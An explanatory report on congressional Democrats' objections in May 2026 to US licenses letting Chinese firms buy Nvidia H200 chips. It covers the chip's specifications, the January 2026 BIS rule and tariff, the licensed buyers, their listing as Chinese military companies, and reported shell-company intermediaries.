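# Congressional Democrats' opposition to Nvidia H200 licenses for Chinese firms, May 2026

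## What is the H200, and why did Chinese firms need a US license to buy it?

In May 2026 two Democratic senators objected to US export licenses that let Chinese companies buy the H200, the American company Nvidia's data-center chip for training and running AI models. Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate minority leader, called the sales dangerous to the US lead in AI. Chris Coons of Delaware said that testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the licenses, seemed to conflict with remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia needs the licenses to sell the chip to Chinese companies. Democrats were then the minority in both chambers of Congress, so Republicans chaired the committees and the senior Democrat on each was its ranking member.

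### The chip

Nvidia released the H200 in 2024 as the most powerful chip of its Hopper generation. Data centers link thousands of chips like it to build AI models over weeks of calculation, called training, and to run the finished models to answer requests, called inference. In the AI field, "compute" means the total amount of calculation that a stock of chips can perform.

US export policy relies mainly on two measurements. Processing power is how many calculations a chip can complete each second, and memory bandwidth is how much data can move between the chip and its memory each second. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis that opposes the H200 sales, that training needs a great deal of both, while inference often depends more on bandwidth.

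Nvidia lists the H200 with 141 gigabytes of memory, with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. Its headline processing speed is 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion.

Regulators convert such figures into a single score, total processing performance (TPP). President Trump's January 2026 tariff proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), sets out the formula:

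TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. Each step counts as two operations, so twice the MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. For the H200, the score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

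The table applies this formula to the H200, two chips from Blackwell (the generation after Hopper), and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet earlier US limits on sales to China. The H20's speed and bandwidth come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, and the Blackwell figures from SemiAnalysis' *B300 vs B200*. The last column uses the performance limits that the Commerce Department adopted in January 2026.

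| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Under the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | about 2,400 | 4.0 | Yes |
| H200 | 1,979 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | Yes |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 | No |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 54,000 | 8.0 | No |

The H200 has about 6.7 times the processing power of the H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Nvidia had sharply reduced the H20's calculating speed but left its memory nearly as fast, so the step up to the H200 matters most for training. Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as the H200 on 8-bit numbers. The B300 scores higher because it can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H200 cannot do.

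The H200 was an older chip by 2026, and Nvidia was already bringing a further generation, Rubin, into production. Nvidia's preliminary figures for Rubin are 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. But in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of AI chips still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

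### Who grants a license, and what the policy used to be

An export license is US government permission to send a controlled product to a named foreign buyer. It allows a sale but does not mean that one took place. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on applications with other agencies. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

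ECRA covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that the controls also cover foreign-made products that contain more than a minimal share of US content. A Taiwanese factory makes the H200, but US export controls can still apply to it.

Two US government lists of foreign firms often come up in arguments about these licenses. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that generally need a license to receive controlled US technology. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, required by section 1260H of a 2021 defense law, names firms that the Pentagon considers tied to China's military, but being on it does not itself bar exports to a firm.

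The United States began controlling exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, when it barred chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. McGuire calculates that the H200 has nine times the processing power that the thresholds allowed. A company could still apply for a license to sell it in China, but BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning officials would refuse unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise. Some lawyers quoted by the Congressional Research Service describe this as "effectively barring" exports. Even the H20 later required a license, and US officials approved its export only in limited quantities.

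### The decision of December 2025 and the rule of January 2026

In November 2025 the administration declined to let Nvidia sell China a version of its Blackwell chip. The H200 was the next candidate for export. Williams reports in *Trump Says U.S. Will Permit Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Lutnick said in late November that the decision was up to the President.

Trump announced the decision on Truth Social on December 8, 2025. In the post, quoted in The National's *US to sell H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025), he allowed sales to "approved customers in China and other countries" under conditions meant to protect national security. He added that Chinese President Xi Jinping had "responded positively" and that the United States would receive 25 percent, but he did not explain 25 percent of what or who would pay it.

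A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on January 15, 2026, rather than the post, changed the regulations by moving the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Officials would no longer start from refusal, but they could still reject an application. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, argued in a bureau press release that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

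The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The H200 qualifies, and so does the MI325X from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The two Blackwell chips in the table exceed both limits.

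To get this treatment, an exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any US customer's order, and that chip factories will not divert capacity that would otherwise serve American users. Total exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS measures this by processing performance, which for a single model is equivalent to counting chips. If Nvidia had delivered one million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The US total covers deliveries from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so a model with a long US sales history has a large allowance.

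Other conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, and that no party to the deal is on the Entity List. It must describe the buyer's physical security and "Know Your Customer" procedures, which check who is really using a service. These checks matter because a company can rent out its chips over the internet. The exporter must also list intended remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A buyer that rents out computing needs permission from BIS before giving an undisclosed user the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model).

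Much of this information has to come from the Chinese buyer through an exporter that wants the sale. BIS commits to confirming the relevant parts "using any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule does not require it to inspect a buyer's data center.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as described in the license application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a sample that it selects from each batch. The test covers the chips' processing performance, memory and connections to other chips, but not who will use them.

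### From Taiwan to China by way of the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan to Nvidia's design. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for H200s sent to China from any other country. An H200 bound for a Chinese buyer therefore goes from Taiwan to the United States before it goes to China.

The chips incur a 25 percent tariff when they arrive in the United States, so the tariff on a $10 million shipment is $2.5 million. Trump imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that the Commerce Secretary has found to threaten national security. The administration used this tariff to collect the 25 percent Trump mentioned in his post.

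The White House proclamation applies the tariff to two narrow bands of performance. The H200 falls in the band with a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 and a bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second, while the H20 is too weak for either. Imports for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff appears to fall mainly on chips bound for China. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund that an importer can often claim when goods leave the country again, so Nvidia cannot recover the duty after sending the chips on to China, even if China turns them away.

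The charge thus takes the legal form of an import tariff, but in practice it works much like an export fee. Attorneys at the Congressional Research Service consider its legality debatable because ECRA forbids license fees and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The laboratory then tests its sample and certifies the result, and Nvidia submits the certificate to BIS. BIS may already have issued the license by then, because it can approve an application based on a commitment to complete the test before export. A company can therefore hold a valid license for chips that no laboratory has tested and that TSMC may not have made yet.

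Once Nvidia has both the license and the certificate, it can export the chips to the named buyer, but Chinese authorities can still refuse to let them in. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 in the months before Trump's announcement, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

### Four events that are easy to confuse

Public statements about "approved" or "sold" chips can refer to any of four events:

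- **US license:** BIS permits an exporter to send H200s to a named buyer.
- **Chinese permission:** authorities in China allow a company to buy the chips or bring them into the country.
- **Order:** the buyer commits itself to a purchase.
- **Shipment:** the chips leave the United States for the buyer.

A lawful delivery needs all four, but the first three need not happen in that order, and any of them can happen without a chip being shipped. A firm can hold a license and place no order, perhaps because it expects its own government to object. It can also place an order and then wait months for a decision from the US or Chinese government.

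On February 24, 2026, weeks after the January rule, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Democratic Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked how many H200s the department had approved for sale. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported from the hearing that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, two months after Trump's announcement.

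## What did Schumer object to on May 14, 2026?

On May 14, 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but that Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips to them. Schumer criticized the sales the same day, saying that the companies had links to China's military and that the sales threatened the US lead in AI.

### The Reuters report

The report's sources named four of the buyers: the online retailers Alibaba and JD.com, the internet company Tencent, and ByteDance, which created TikTok. Each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, directly from Nvidia or through an approved distributor. The distributors included Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, and Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer.

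If there were exactly ten buyers, their allowances would let them buy at most 750,000 chips in total, a figure Reuters did not give. Under the January rule's 50 percent cap, Nvidia would have to deliver 1.5 million H200s to American users before it could send that many to China.

Reuters relied on three people who spoke anonymously, and two of them gave the limit of 75,000. Lenovo confirmed part of the account on the record, telling Reuters that it was "one of several companies approved to sell H200 in China". The Commerce Department declined to comment, and Nvidia, Foxconn and the four named buyers did not respond.

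One source said that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of a change on the US side, though what had changed was unclear. Another said pressure was growing in Beijing to block the orders or vet them closely. Chinese officials feared that imports would weaken the country's effort to develop its own AI chips. They also worried that someone could tamper with the chips as they passed through the United States.

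Huang was then traveling with Trump to a summit with Xi in Beijing. The White House had not listed him in the delegation at first, but Trump invited him and picked him up in Alaska on the way. Nvidia had much to gain from the trip. It once held about 95 percent of China's market for advanced chips, but Huang said its share there of AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) had effectively fallen to zero. The US had already approved sales to the companies that Reuters named, so Nvidia now needed Beijing to let them buy.

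### What Schumer wrote and said

On May 14, 2026, Schumer criticized the sales in a post on X. Benzinga's *Chuck Schumer Says Trump's Plan To Sell AI Chips To Military-Linked Chinese* (2026) quotes one sentence of the post, which says that giving China the technology "is dangerous and threatens our lead in the AI race". The article also paraphrases him as saying that the companies had alleged connections to Beijing's military ambitions, but the quoted sentence does not mention the military. The phrase "military-linked" comes from the headline, which is weak evidence of his exact words because Benzinga produced the article partly with AI tools.

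Benzinga's headline is a fair summary of Schumer's position, because he made the accusation himself in a Senate floor speech a day into Trump's trip. In the speech, published as Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Warning President Trump To Protect America's Economic Interests*, he said Trump was moving ahead with sales to Chinese companies "that are linked with the Chinese military". He then made almost the same statement as in the post, calling China's access to the technology dangerous and a threat to the US lead in AI. His office also applied Benzinga's phrase "Chinese military-linked" to two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, in *Citing Core National Security And Economic Reasons Schumer Demands Apple Reject Chinese*.

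In his floor speech, Schumer did not name the H200 or any of the buyers, and he gave no evidence for the military links. He said the United States was "just giving it away", although the Chinese companies would pay for the chips and the US government would collect its 25 percent. He also called the technology "premier", but Nvidia was already selling much faster Blackwell chips to other customers. Chips took up only one paragraph of the speech. His wider complaint was that Xi would out-negotiate Trump, and he also brought up Taiwan, Chinese electric vehicles and fentanyl.

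Schumer's two claims about the chips need different evidence. Anyone who knows the buyers' names can check for military ties by looking them up on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A listing would support his claim about military ties, but it would not show that a company planned to give its H200s to the army.

The claim about the US lead is a prediction, and whether it proves right depends on how many chips reach China, what Chinese companies could use instead, and how much compute American companies have. Even a Chinese company with no military ties could use H200s to train a model that competes with American ones. Licensing a company on the Pentagon's list would not affect the US lead if no chips arrived.

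Schumer expanded on his concern about the lead in another floor speech, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Warning Trump Not To Sell America Out*. He warned that Trump might let China buy both AI chips and chipmaking equipment "so they can catch up", which he considered a threat to American jobs as well as national security.

### Where the argument came from

Schumer had made a similar case about the Middle East a year earlier. After Trump announced deals in May 2025 to sell AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Schumer and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts led a letter of protest to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Coons, Jack Reed, Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin also signed it. Senate Democrats' *Trump’s Middle East Chip Deals Are the ‘Art Of The Steal’* contains the letter's text.

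In that letter, the senators worried that China would gain access to the chips indirectly. They wrote that the two Gulf countries had worked with the Chinese technology company Huawei, held exercises with China's army and built relationships with its military universities. China's military might therefore use data centers in the Gulf to train AI models that would threaten American troops. The senators also expected American startups to wait longer for chips, since Nvidia had a backlog of Blackwell orders through the end of 2025. Over the long term, they feared that AI companies would build data centers abroad and that the US lead would shrink.

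The next dispute was over direct sales to China. In July 2025 Schumer and other senior Democrats wrote to Lutnick about the decision to allow H20 exports. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), they pointed out that as recently as April the administration had treated China's access to such chips as a serious security risk. In August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in exchange for a fee. Six senators, Warner, Schumer, Reed, Jeanne Shaheen, Coons and Warren, wrote to him in protest (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal*, 2025).

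Trump's December 8 announcement went further, because the H200 is far better suited to training AI models than the H20. Schumer responded on the Senate floor the next day, in remarks Senate Democrats published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision To Allow Sales*. He said China would use the chips to strengthen its military and its technological edge. He argued that the country would lose much more if China took the lead in AI than Nvidia and the government would make from the sales. He urged Trump to reverse the decision and asked why Republican senators were not outraged.

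Schumer's main evidence in December was a statement by Trump's own Justice Department. The department had acted against a chip-smuggling operation the day before and had described the chips as "integral to modern military applications". This supports Schumer's point that the chips have military value, but it is weaker evidence against licensed sales, since the department was describing illegal exports rather than sales to customers Commerce would approve.

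Eight Democratic senators, not including Schumer, issued a joint statement that month, which Senator Jack Reed's office published in *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*. Reed, Shaheen and Warren were the ranking members of the Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Banking committees. Coons, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim were ranking members of subcommittees on defense spending, foreign affairs spending, and national security and trade. The other two signers were Michael Bennet of the Intelligence Committee and Slotkin of the Homeland Security Committee.

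The eight senators called the decision "a colossal economic and national security failure". They predicted that China's military would use the chips to make its weapons deadlier and carry out more effective cyberattacks on American businesses and critical infrastructure. They also expected the chips to strengthen China's economy and manufacturing.

To support their view that the H200 would help China compete, the senators said that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had said the week before that its lack of advanced American-designed chips was the biggest obstacle to competing with US companies. That remark is better evidence about the US lead than about weapons. The senators did not explain how the military would get the chips, how many it would need or how soon they expected the effects.

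Some Republicans agreed with them. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House select committee on competition with China, said the Chinese Communist Party would use the chips for its military and for surveillance. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America' after greenlighting Nvidia AI chip*, his committee added that the sales could help China catch up with the United States "in total compute".

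### What was new in May

The main news in May was that some of the buyers' names and a quantity became public. In December Trump had mentioned only "approved customers", and the January rule set conditions for buyers without naming any. Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reported that Coons was still asking Lutnick for figures in early May. Reuters noted that nobody had previously reported who the approved buyers were.

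These details made the Democrats' claims easier to test. Readers could check the four named firms for military ties, and analysts could use the limit of 75,000 chips per customer to estimate how much compute the sales might add in China.

Schumer's argument had changed little since December, when he called the sales dangerous, tied them to China's military and warned about the AI race. Only his description of the military danger changed. In December he said that China would use the chips to strengthen its military, which could happen no matter who bought them. In May he said that the buyers themselves had links to the military, a narrower claim that public records can help settle.

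### Replies from Nvidia and the White House

Nvidia and the White House had both answered the Democrats' argument in August 2025, when Schumer and his colleagues objected to the sale of H20s and similar AMD chips for a 15 percent fee. Neowin's *Top Senate Democrats raise alarms about selling AI chips to China* includes both replies. An Nvidia spokesperson denied that selling the chips would strengthen anyone's military and argued that sales would have helped the United States win over developers around the world.

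White House spokesman Kush Desai instead questioned the Democrats' consistency, calling their complaint "quite rich" and saying they had been "totally MIA" over the Biden administration's handling of the H20. Even if he was right, that would not show whether the H200 would help China's military.

Nvidia defended the H200 decision in December by saying that the Commerce Department would vet the customers. Its spokesperson told Fox News that selling to approved commercial buyers "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America". If the department licensed companies with real military ties, as Schumer said in May, that defense would be much weaker.

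### Other Democrats in May

In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump’s Clearing the Sale of Advanced AI*, Warren said that after Huang's last-minute invitation to board Air Force One, "we all knew what was coming". She accused Trump of handing Xi some of America's most advanced AI chips, possibly to win favor with Xi or with Huang, who had helped pay for Trump's White House ballroom.

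Her statement suggests that the clearances followed from the invitation, which is hard to reconcile with Reuters' description of deals that had US approval and then stalled on the Chinese side. Lutnick had also told a Senate hearing in April that Beijing was not letting Chinese companies buy the chips. Both points suggest that the administration had issued at least some of the licenses before Huang boarded the plane.

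Warren also said that Nvidia now had "a green light to prioritize China over U.S. customers", including startups and universities. McGuire similarly told Reuters that more Nvidia chips for China would mean fewer for American companies. The January rule's condition on US orders is meant to prevent this, and Warren did not say why she expected it to fail.

Late in the month, Warren's staff made a longer case in the Senate Banking Committee minority staff's *President Trump's Trip to China*. They said the sales could be worth up to $26 billion. That would be about $35,000 per chip for 750,000 chips. They also reported that Trump had bought between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia stock, and that Huang or his company had donated to the ballroom and Trump's inauguration. These facts raise the question of a conflict of interest, but the staff offered no direct evidence that the stock or the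 donations influenced the licenses.

On security, the staff relied partly on public warnings from Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, and General Joshua Rudd, the director of the National Security Agency, that sales of advanced AI chips to China could put national security at risk. The staff also supplied some of the evidence missing from Schumer's speech, writing that Trump's own Defense Department described some of the companies reportedly receiving chips as "Chinese Military Companies".

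## Which companies were licensed, and were they linked to China's military?

The licensed buyers included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Only Tencent was on the list on May 14, 2026, when Reuters named some of the buyers and Schumer criticized the sales. The Pentagon added the other three on June 8. The House Foreign Affairs Committee drew attention to the four companies on November 19, when it published Commerce Department records of licenses to sell AI chips to China. According to a BIS summary in those records, BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips by May 11.

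A company can also have military links without being on that list. It might supply China's armed forces, or the Chinese state might be able to force it to help them. The two kinds of link involve different kinds of evidence, and the evidence is much stronger for some buyers than for others.

### What BIS approved

Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records under a power that ECRA gives Congress. According to the committee's accompanying press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), exporters asked to sell about 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about one in four. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact request as 3,444,160 chips.

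The approved chips consisted of 579,868 Nvidia H200s and 300,000 AMD MI325Xs. Headlines in November usually gave the combined total, but the dispute in May was about the H200, so the H200 count is the relevant comparison for the senators' statements. It is about 170,000 below the maximum of 750,000 for ten buyers.

The table shows the quantities for the four buyers and the dates the Pentagon added them to its list. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) also reported the quantities.

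| Buyer | Chips approved by May 11, 2026 | Share of all approved chips | Joined the Pentagon's list | On the list on May 14, when Schumer posted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% | January 2025 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% | June 8, 2026 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% | June 8, 2026 | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% | June 8, 2026 | No |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% | | |
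| Total | 879,868 | 100% | | |

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, and BYD makes electric cars. News reports have named all four companies as approved buyers of Nvidia's H200. Tencent's total is exactly twice the reported limit per customer, possibly because BIS gave a Tencent subsidiary its own allowance or because some of the chips are AMD's.

BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 2.6 million chips, since some applications may still have been pending on May 11 and BIS can approve fewer chips than an exporter requests. On December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. By May, Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for about a third of that number.

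Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took the overall ratio as a sign of restraint. "It doesn't sound to me like they're approving everything they got willy nilly," he told CNBC, as quoted in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The ratio suggests that BIS held down the volume, but it is much weaker evidence that BIS looked closely at the buyers, since an official can halve an order without asking who will use the chips.

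### Why 21 approvals can mean about ten buyers

Reuters counted around ten approved companies in May, but the BIS summary shows 21 approvals. The two numbers count different things.

Reuters counted companies that could buy the H200, while BIS counted applications for both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. A company that wanted chips from both would need at least two licenses. The same buyer could also appear on several Nvidia applications, for example if its subsidiaries applied separately or it planned to get servers from more than one supplier.

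The total of 579,868 H200s is consistent with about ten buyers. For example, seven companies could have been approved for the limit of 75,000 each. Adding the amounts approved for Baidu and BYD would bring the total to 572,000, leaving 7,868 for a tenth company. The total covers at most seven full allowances, so if there were ten buyers, at least three were approved for less than the limit.

Later counts were higher. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that the group of licensed buyers had grown. In November, people familiar with the approvals told the New York Times that the department had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s, according to a summary in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). That total includes firms that assemble servers for other companies and firms that will use them.

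The same people said that Baidu, BYD and Tesla Shanghai each had approval for tens of thousands of chips, but the May summary lists only 4,000 for BYD. BIS may have approved more for BYD after May 11, or the newspaper's sources may have been imprecise. Some of the licensed firms in China may be subsidiaries of American companies, as Tesla Shanghai is, and "military-linked" would be an odd label for them.

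### On the Pentagon's list

The list covers companies operating in the United States whose ties to China's army may be only indirect. It also reflects concern about "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian companies and technology to strengthen the armed forces, so it extends well beyond arms makers. NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* noted that the June update named well-known private companies not usually thought of as defense businesses.

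Tencent joined the Pentagon's 1260H list in January 2025, almost a year before Trump allowed H200 sales. ANI's *United States adds popular Chinese firms to Pentagon's “Chinese military company” list* (2026) mentions Tencent as a listed company, but not as a June addition. *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, includes Alibaba, Baidu and BYD among 17 companies that received their own listings for the first time on June 8. That was four weeks after the date of the BIS summary and 25 days after Schumer's post.

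On the strict test, Schumer was right about Tencent and early about the others. Alibaba, one of the four buyers Reuters named in May, joined the list in June. Warren's staff wrote in late May that the Defense Department described some of the reported buyers as "Chinese Military Companies". That description already applied to Tencent but did not yet officially apply to Alibaba.

In November, McGuire called it "astonishing" that companies on the list had received over 30 percent of the chips, and questioned whether Commerce had conducted a serious security review. The four companies did account for 31 percent of the approvals, though not necessarily of deliveries. But by the date of the BIS summary, the Pentagon had formally listed only Tencent, which accounted for 17 percent of the approvals.

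#### The version withdrawn in February

The Pentagon had tried to expand the list in February 2026. It posted an update in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and quickly withdrew it without explanation, according to Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions. Kim (2026) reported that the withdrawal came within minutes. Caixin's *Pentagon Adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Nio to Chinese Military-Linked List* (2026) reported that the department released and retracted the document twice before making it final.

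The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* treats the February document and the June list as the same update. If so, the Pentagon had probably decided to name Alibaba, Baidu and BYD while BIS was still working on H200 licenses. However, the February version had 154 companies, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*, and the June version had 188.

This weakens the defense that BIS could not have known the companies' status. The Defense Department normally helps review applications for sensitive exports, and its own staff had prepared the list. Kim also noted that the Pentagon reissued the list only after the summit between Trump and Xi. The administration may have held it back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, in which case the June date reflects diplomacy more than when officials reached their view of Alibaba. The Pentagon has not given a reason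 for the timing, so this is a guess.

#### What a listing does

The main direct penalty for a listed company is the loss of Pentagon business. From June 30, 2026, the department could no longer sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later. The January rule bans Entity List parties but has no similar ban for companies on the Pentagon's list.

A Pentagon listing could still matter to an exporter, because the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns that doing business with a listed company carries risks under separate rules on exports to "military end users" in China. An exporter that knows the Pentagon's view of its customer has more reason to check whether the customer is a military end user. Nvidia and BIS had that reason to check Tencent throughout the licensing process.

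The designation is a judgment by US officials, in this case Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026). Officials also revise the list, and the June update removed ten firms. The Online Citizen's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to Chinese military firms list* (2026) reported that China and several of the companies, including the drug maker WuXi AppTec, rejected the Pentagon's allegations and denied military affiliations. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD did not immediately respond to Reuters when the committee published the license records in November.

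### Supplying the military

The committee's press release names two buyers, Tencent and Alibaba, and relies on the Pentagon's designation of both. It cites no evidence that either company sells goods or computing to China's armed forces. Such evidence would be more serious than the designation.

In July, Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that China's military might use each chip directly, but did not identify a licensed chip that had reached it. Burnham also argued that H200s would relieve a shortage of good chips at companies with ties to the defense industry, giving China time to move to its own chips. This could happen even if every buyer obeyed its license, but the argument stretches "military-linked" to cover almost any help to a large Chinese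 technology company.

The licenses forbid military use. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on July 14 that the bureau had screened the buyers, refused some purchases and required buyers to accept inspections. FDD noted that he did not say whether any inspection had taken place. Without inspections, BIS would depend largely on what the exporter and the buyer told it.

The New York Times reported more specific links among less famous companies, saying that some approved firms had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. The Times of AI summary gives Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang as examples. Such ties are a good reason to investigate a buyer, but the strength of this evidence depends on the size of the stake and whether the supplier has any access to the buyer's computers. A military supplier that controlled the buyer could probably use its chips, whereas a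 shared minority investor would be weak evidence of a military link.

### Approved firms with empty offices

The newspaper found that two companies, New Matrix and Maginfra, had no visible presence at their listed addresses. Both names also appear on Nvidia applications in the committee's records.

On November 7, 2026, the Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into AI servers. The company was 17 months old, founded about half a year before Trump allowed the sales. Its address was in an industrial park on the northwest edge of Beijing, where the reporters found an unfinished space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the park's management had no record of it.

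Two of New Matrix's main owners appeared in Chinese corporate records of companies linked to Li Bin and Wise Road, the private equity firm he founded, which Commerce put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road, but the US government has not announced such a finding. New Matrix did not respond to the Times.

The newspaper had reported on Maginfra in September. It found an office that appeared unused, and analysts linked the company to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

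Accounts of the findings disagree about what these firms were allowed to do. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* calls both approved purchasers. Times of AI says New Matrix had approval to assemble servers, and describes Maginfra more loosely as an approved "handler" of H200s. The committee's press release supports the Times of AI account, saying Nvidia had asked to "depend on possible chip-smuggling fronts to facilitate" sales to Chinese companies. New Matrix is therefore best described as an assembler. Maginfra was probably also an intermediary, though its exact role is less clear.

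An assembler matters because it handles the chips. The main worry is diversion, where chips go to someone other than the licensed user. A large internet company may be who it claims to be, but its chips could still be diverted while another firm is building them into servers.

The January rule regulates the final buyer more closely than this stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies its "Know Your Customer" requirement to the "ultimate consignee", the company that ends up with the chips. The requirement may not cover a firm that only assembles servers and passes them on. The laboratory test takes place before export, so it cannot detect whether chips are diverted in Beijing. The ban on Entity List parties covers everyone in the deal, but New Matrix and Maginfra were only reported to have ties to listed firms.

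An empty registered office does not by itself prove smuggling, since a young company might use one address for its paperwork and work in a factory elsewhere. But a firm licensed to handle valuable controlled chips should be able to say where it keeps them, and neither company answered CNBC's questions. Mast called both "fake companies" and said it would be a tremendous concern "if" BIS had approved sales to them.

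The committee's documents raise the same concern about a third firm named in Nvidia's applications, Aivres Systems. They also indicate that every application from Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr. If so, the rating did little to help BIS distinguish the applications naming New Matrix and Maginfra from those for established companies.

Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times that neither Commerce nor Nvidia seemed to be doing the checks needed to enforce the license terms. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

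### Open to pressure from the Chinese state

Coons argues that a Chinese company is a risk because the state could make it share its chips, models or data, even if the company objected. This argument applies even to companies that are not on the Pentagon's list and have no military contracts. FDD similarly says that ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek have extensive ties to Beijing, although it describes only Alibaba as being on the list.

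Reuters reported in May that Chinese companies with US permission to buy H200s had held back after guidance from Beijing. This gives some support to the premise, because a government that can stop its largest technology companies from buying chips they want can probably also influence how they use the chips they have. It does not show that Beijing has asked any of these buyers to run military work on H200s.

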